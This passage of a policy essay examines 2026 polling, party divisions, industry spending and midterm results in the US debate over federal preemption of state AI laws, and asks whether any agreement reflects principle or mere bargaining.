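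| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 adults | "The federal government" or "state governments" should "take the lead on regulating" AI | Federal 52%, states 15%, unsure 33% | Democrats 57–15 for federal, Republicans 47–15 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Let states act until Congress passes rules, let them set rules indefinitely, or bar them from regulating | 50%, 20% and 16% | At most 20% in any party would bar states |

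The Institute for Family Studies named no federal replacement for state laws, so someone who wanted a strict national law could still oppose blocking the states. The mention of a military spending bill may also have put off people who dislike unrelated additions to such bills.

TechNet's question had the opposite bias. It had no "unsure" option, and it came after questions about China winning the AI race and America setting standards for the world. TechNet then gave the same voters a series of mostly favorable statements about national rules and repeated the question. Support rose only from 71 to 76 percent.

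In Annenberg's poll, which used more neutral wording, a third of respondents were unsure, and 78 percent of the rest wanted the federal government to lead. This suggests that TechNet's majority was not just a product of its questionnaire. But the federal government can lead without forbidding states to act. In TechNet's poll, 70 percent agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", so most respondents do not seem to have been demanding a ceiling.

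The AI Policy Institute found that voters' support for banning a local data center depended on the alternative. Fifty-seven percent chose the ban over a data center built under no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent chose it over one with mandatory safeguards. Opposition to preemption might also shrink if pollsters paired it with a strong federal law.

The most common answer to the AI Policy Institute's question about the states was to let them act until Congress does. That fits both the opposition to a bare ban and the support for a national policy. But the central issue is still open, because none of these four questions separates people who want Congress to set a floor for state rules from people who want a ceiling.

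Campaign groups' polls are less useful here. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports wide opposition in the two sponsors' districts. But the group described the sponsors' June draft as blocking any state law that "relates to" AI development. The draft's phrase is "specifically regulating", which is narrower.

### Parties, companies and donors

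Opposition to the 2025 moratorium was broad, but some of it was conditional. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Senator Blackburn said that states must stay free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. On that view, a good enough federal law would justify preemption. The 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium also objected to the lack of a federal replacement, but that objection does not show how many of them would accept a federal law that bars stricter state rules.

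Republicans remain divided over AI. *Poll* (2026) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's preemption effort and promoted an AI "bill of rights", which failed. The Trump administration told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, which would have required transparency from companies.

Democrats have also disagreed about preemption. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided taking a position on it in late 2025, according to Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*, although the group's poll found 70 percent of Democratic voters wanted their leaders to oppose it. When Trahan joined Obernolte on the June draft, ARI ran advertisements in her state urging her to reject a ban on state AI laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake".

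Groups that criticized the draft wanted different changes, so a revision that won over one could easily lose another's support. Roll Call reports that NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". The Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

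The leading developers accept some safety duties, at least when those duties are voluntary. Around the start of October 2026, Trump said that several had agreed to follow safety principles that included independent audits, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The agreements were voluntary and set no consequences for breaking them, so they are weak evidence that the companies would support the same duties in a law with penalties.

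Political spending shows how much donors care about the result. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, along with individual executives and investors, gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The total does not show how much went to each side of the preemption dispute. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them. Groups that favor regulation also spent money (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). By late October, the industry's groups were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

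### What the midterms change

From January 2027, Democrats will decide which AI bills reach a vote in either chamber, so a moratorium without federal rules has almost no chance in the new Congress. They will also be able to compel testimony through the committees they control. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), Democrats plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm.

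Passing a law will be harder. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might win 56 Senate seats and up to 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

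Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, to pass in early 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. Claims Journal is more doubtful because Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, but it quotes an analyst who thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome his opposition. Trump has wanted preemption since 2025, so he would probably insist on some of it before signing a bill. The election may therefore affect the terms of a compromise more than whether one is needed.

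It is also unclear how much of a mandate voters gave Congress on AI. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor, and more than 40 local measures on data centers, nearly all of which resulted in limits. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside those measures and some local races. A vote against a data center may also reflect concerns about electricity bills or land, and it is weak evidence of voters' views on audits or preemption.

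### Principle or bargain?

The similarity of the three frontier laws shows agreement on what the rules should contain, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote showed agreement on rejecting one proposal, but neither shows people's reasons. Cruz voted with the majority only because his deal had collapsed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* presents the variety of motives as a strength. The National Conference of State Legislatures by itself gave three objections: federal overreach, danger to children's privacy and disruption of infrastructure investment.

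People can support an agreement for different reasons and still have an overlapping consensus rather than a mere truce, or modus vivendi, as long as those reasons are moral ones that would survive a change in power. AI polls could at most show agreement on a principle that might form part of such a consensus, such as keeping powerful technology under human control.

Trahan's article shows one side of the negotiation asking for more as its power grows. She writes that requirements like the FRONTIER Act's had seemed the most her side could get while Republicans ran Congress. After the election, she calls them "table stakes". She is revising the bill to place evaluators inside the largest developers, require companies to report near misses, and let the government pause models when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately.

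This looks like a truce whose terms shift with the balance of power, but it does not prove that Trahan lacked principles. Someone can believe in strict oversight, settle for less while in the minority and ask for more after winning. She also cites other reasons for the change, including feedback on the bill and new dangers such as AI systems that improve themselves. What each side gave up is a better test of whether they agree. If Democrats accept limits on state law only while they need Republican votes, and Republicans accept audits only in exchange for those limits, they have only struck a bargain.

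Another test is whether people apply their views on state power consistently. Someone who supports preemption because companies need one rule should still support it if that rule is strict. Someone who defends California's laws because states have a right to differ should be uneasy about a federal minimum that Texas could not go below. A person who wants strong protection from whichever government will provide it can favor that minimum without contradiction, but their reason for defending California's laws is not federalism.

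Pollsters could test this directly by telling half their respondents that a Democratic Congress would write the national rule and the other half that the Trump administration would. If members of the same party answered very differently in the two groups, that would suggest that opinions about federal authority depend on who holds it. Annenberg's question on federal or state leadership already offers a partial check. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House when it was asked, yet Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want federal leadership. Repeating the question in 2027 would show whether Republican support for federal leadership falls once Democrats run Congress.

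Public Citizen, which opposes preemption, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored keeping rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This suggests that support in both parties is more than casual, although the slowdown was hypothetical.

### What a sunset suggests

The June draft's preemption clause would have expired after three years. According to Roll Call, so would the authority of the federal center that would have licensed the outside verifiers. People write terms like these when they do not trust the other side to keep an agreement. Supporters of uniform rules and supporters of federal oversight would each have lost something important at about the same time, so both would have had a reason to return to negotiations.

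But even people who fully agree on the goal may want a sunset, because they doubt that they have chosen the right rules for a technology that changes this fast. Legislators who wanted the deadline mainly for learning would probably require an evaluation before it and say what results would justify renewal. Without those provisions, a deadline in the next presidential term looks more like a bet on who will be in power.

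The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no end date, but that does not prove lasting agreement either. Trahan was rewriting the bill just over four months after introducing it.

### Whether a bargain is enough

One can reply that Congress does not need to know anyone's deeper motives. Legislators trade votes on most major laws, and citizens obey the resulting laws because they accept the process. Rawls himself accepted such bargains within a constitution that people honor on moral grounds. If a federal AI law passes fairly and respects basic rights, the bargaining behind it does not make it illegitimate. People may later come to support the law on principle as they get used to it and see that it works.

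This reply is convincing about legitimacy but less reassuring about protection, because a later Congress could repeal the federal audit and reporting duties but leave preemption in place. States could not then restore their own rules on those subjects, and the public would have neither federal nor state rules. Congress could reduce this danger by writing into the original law that preemption on each subject ends whenever the matching federal duty does.
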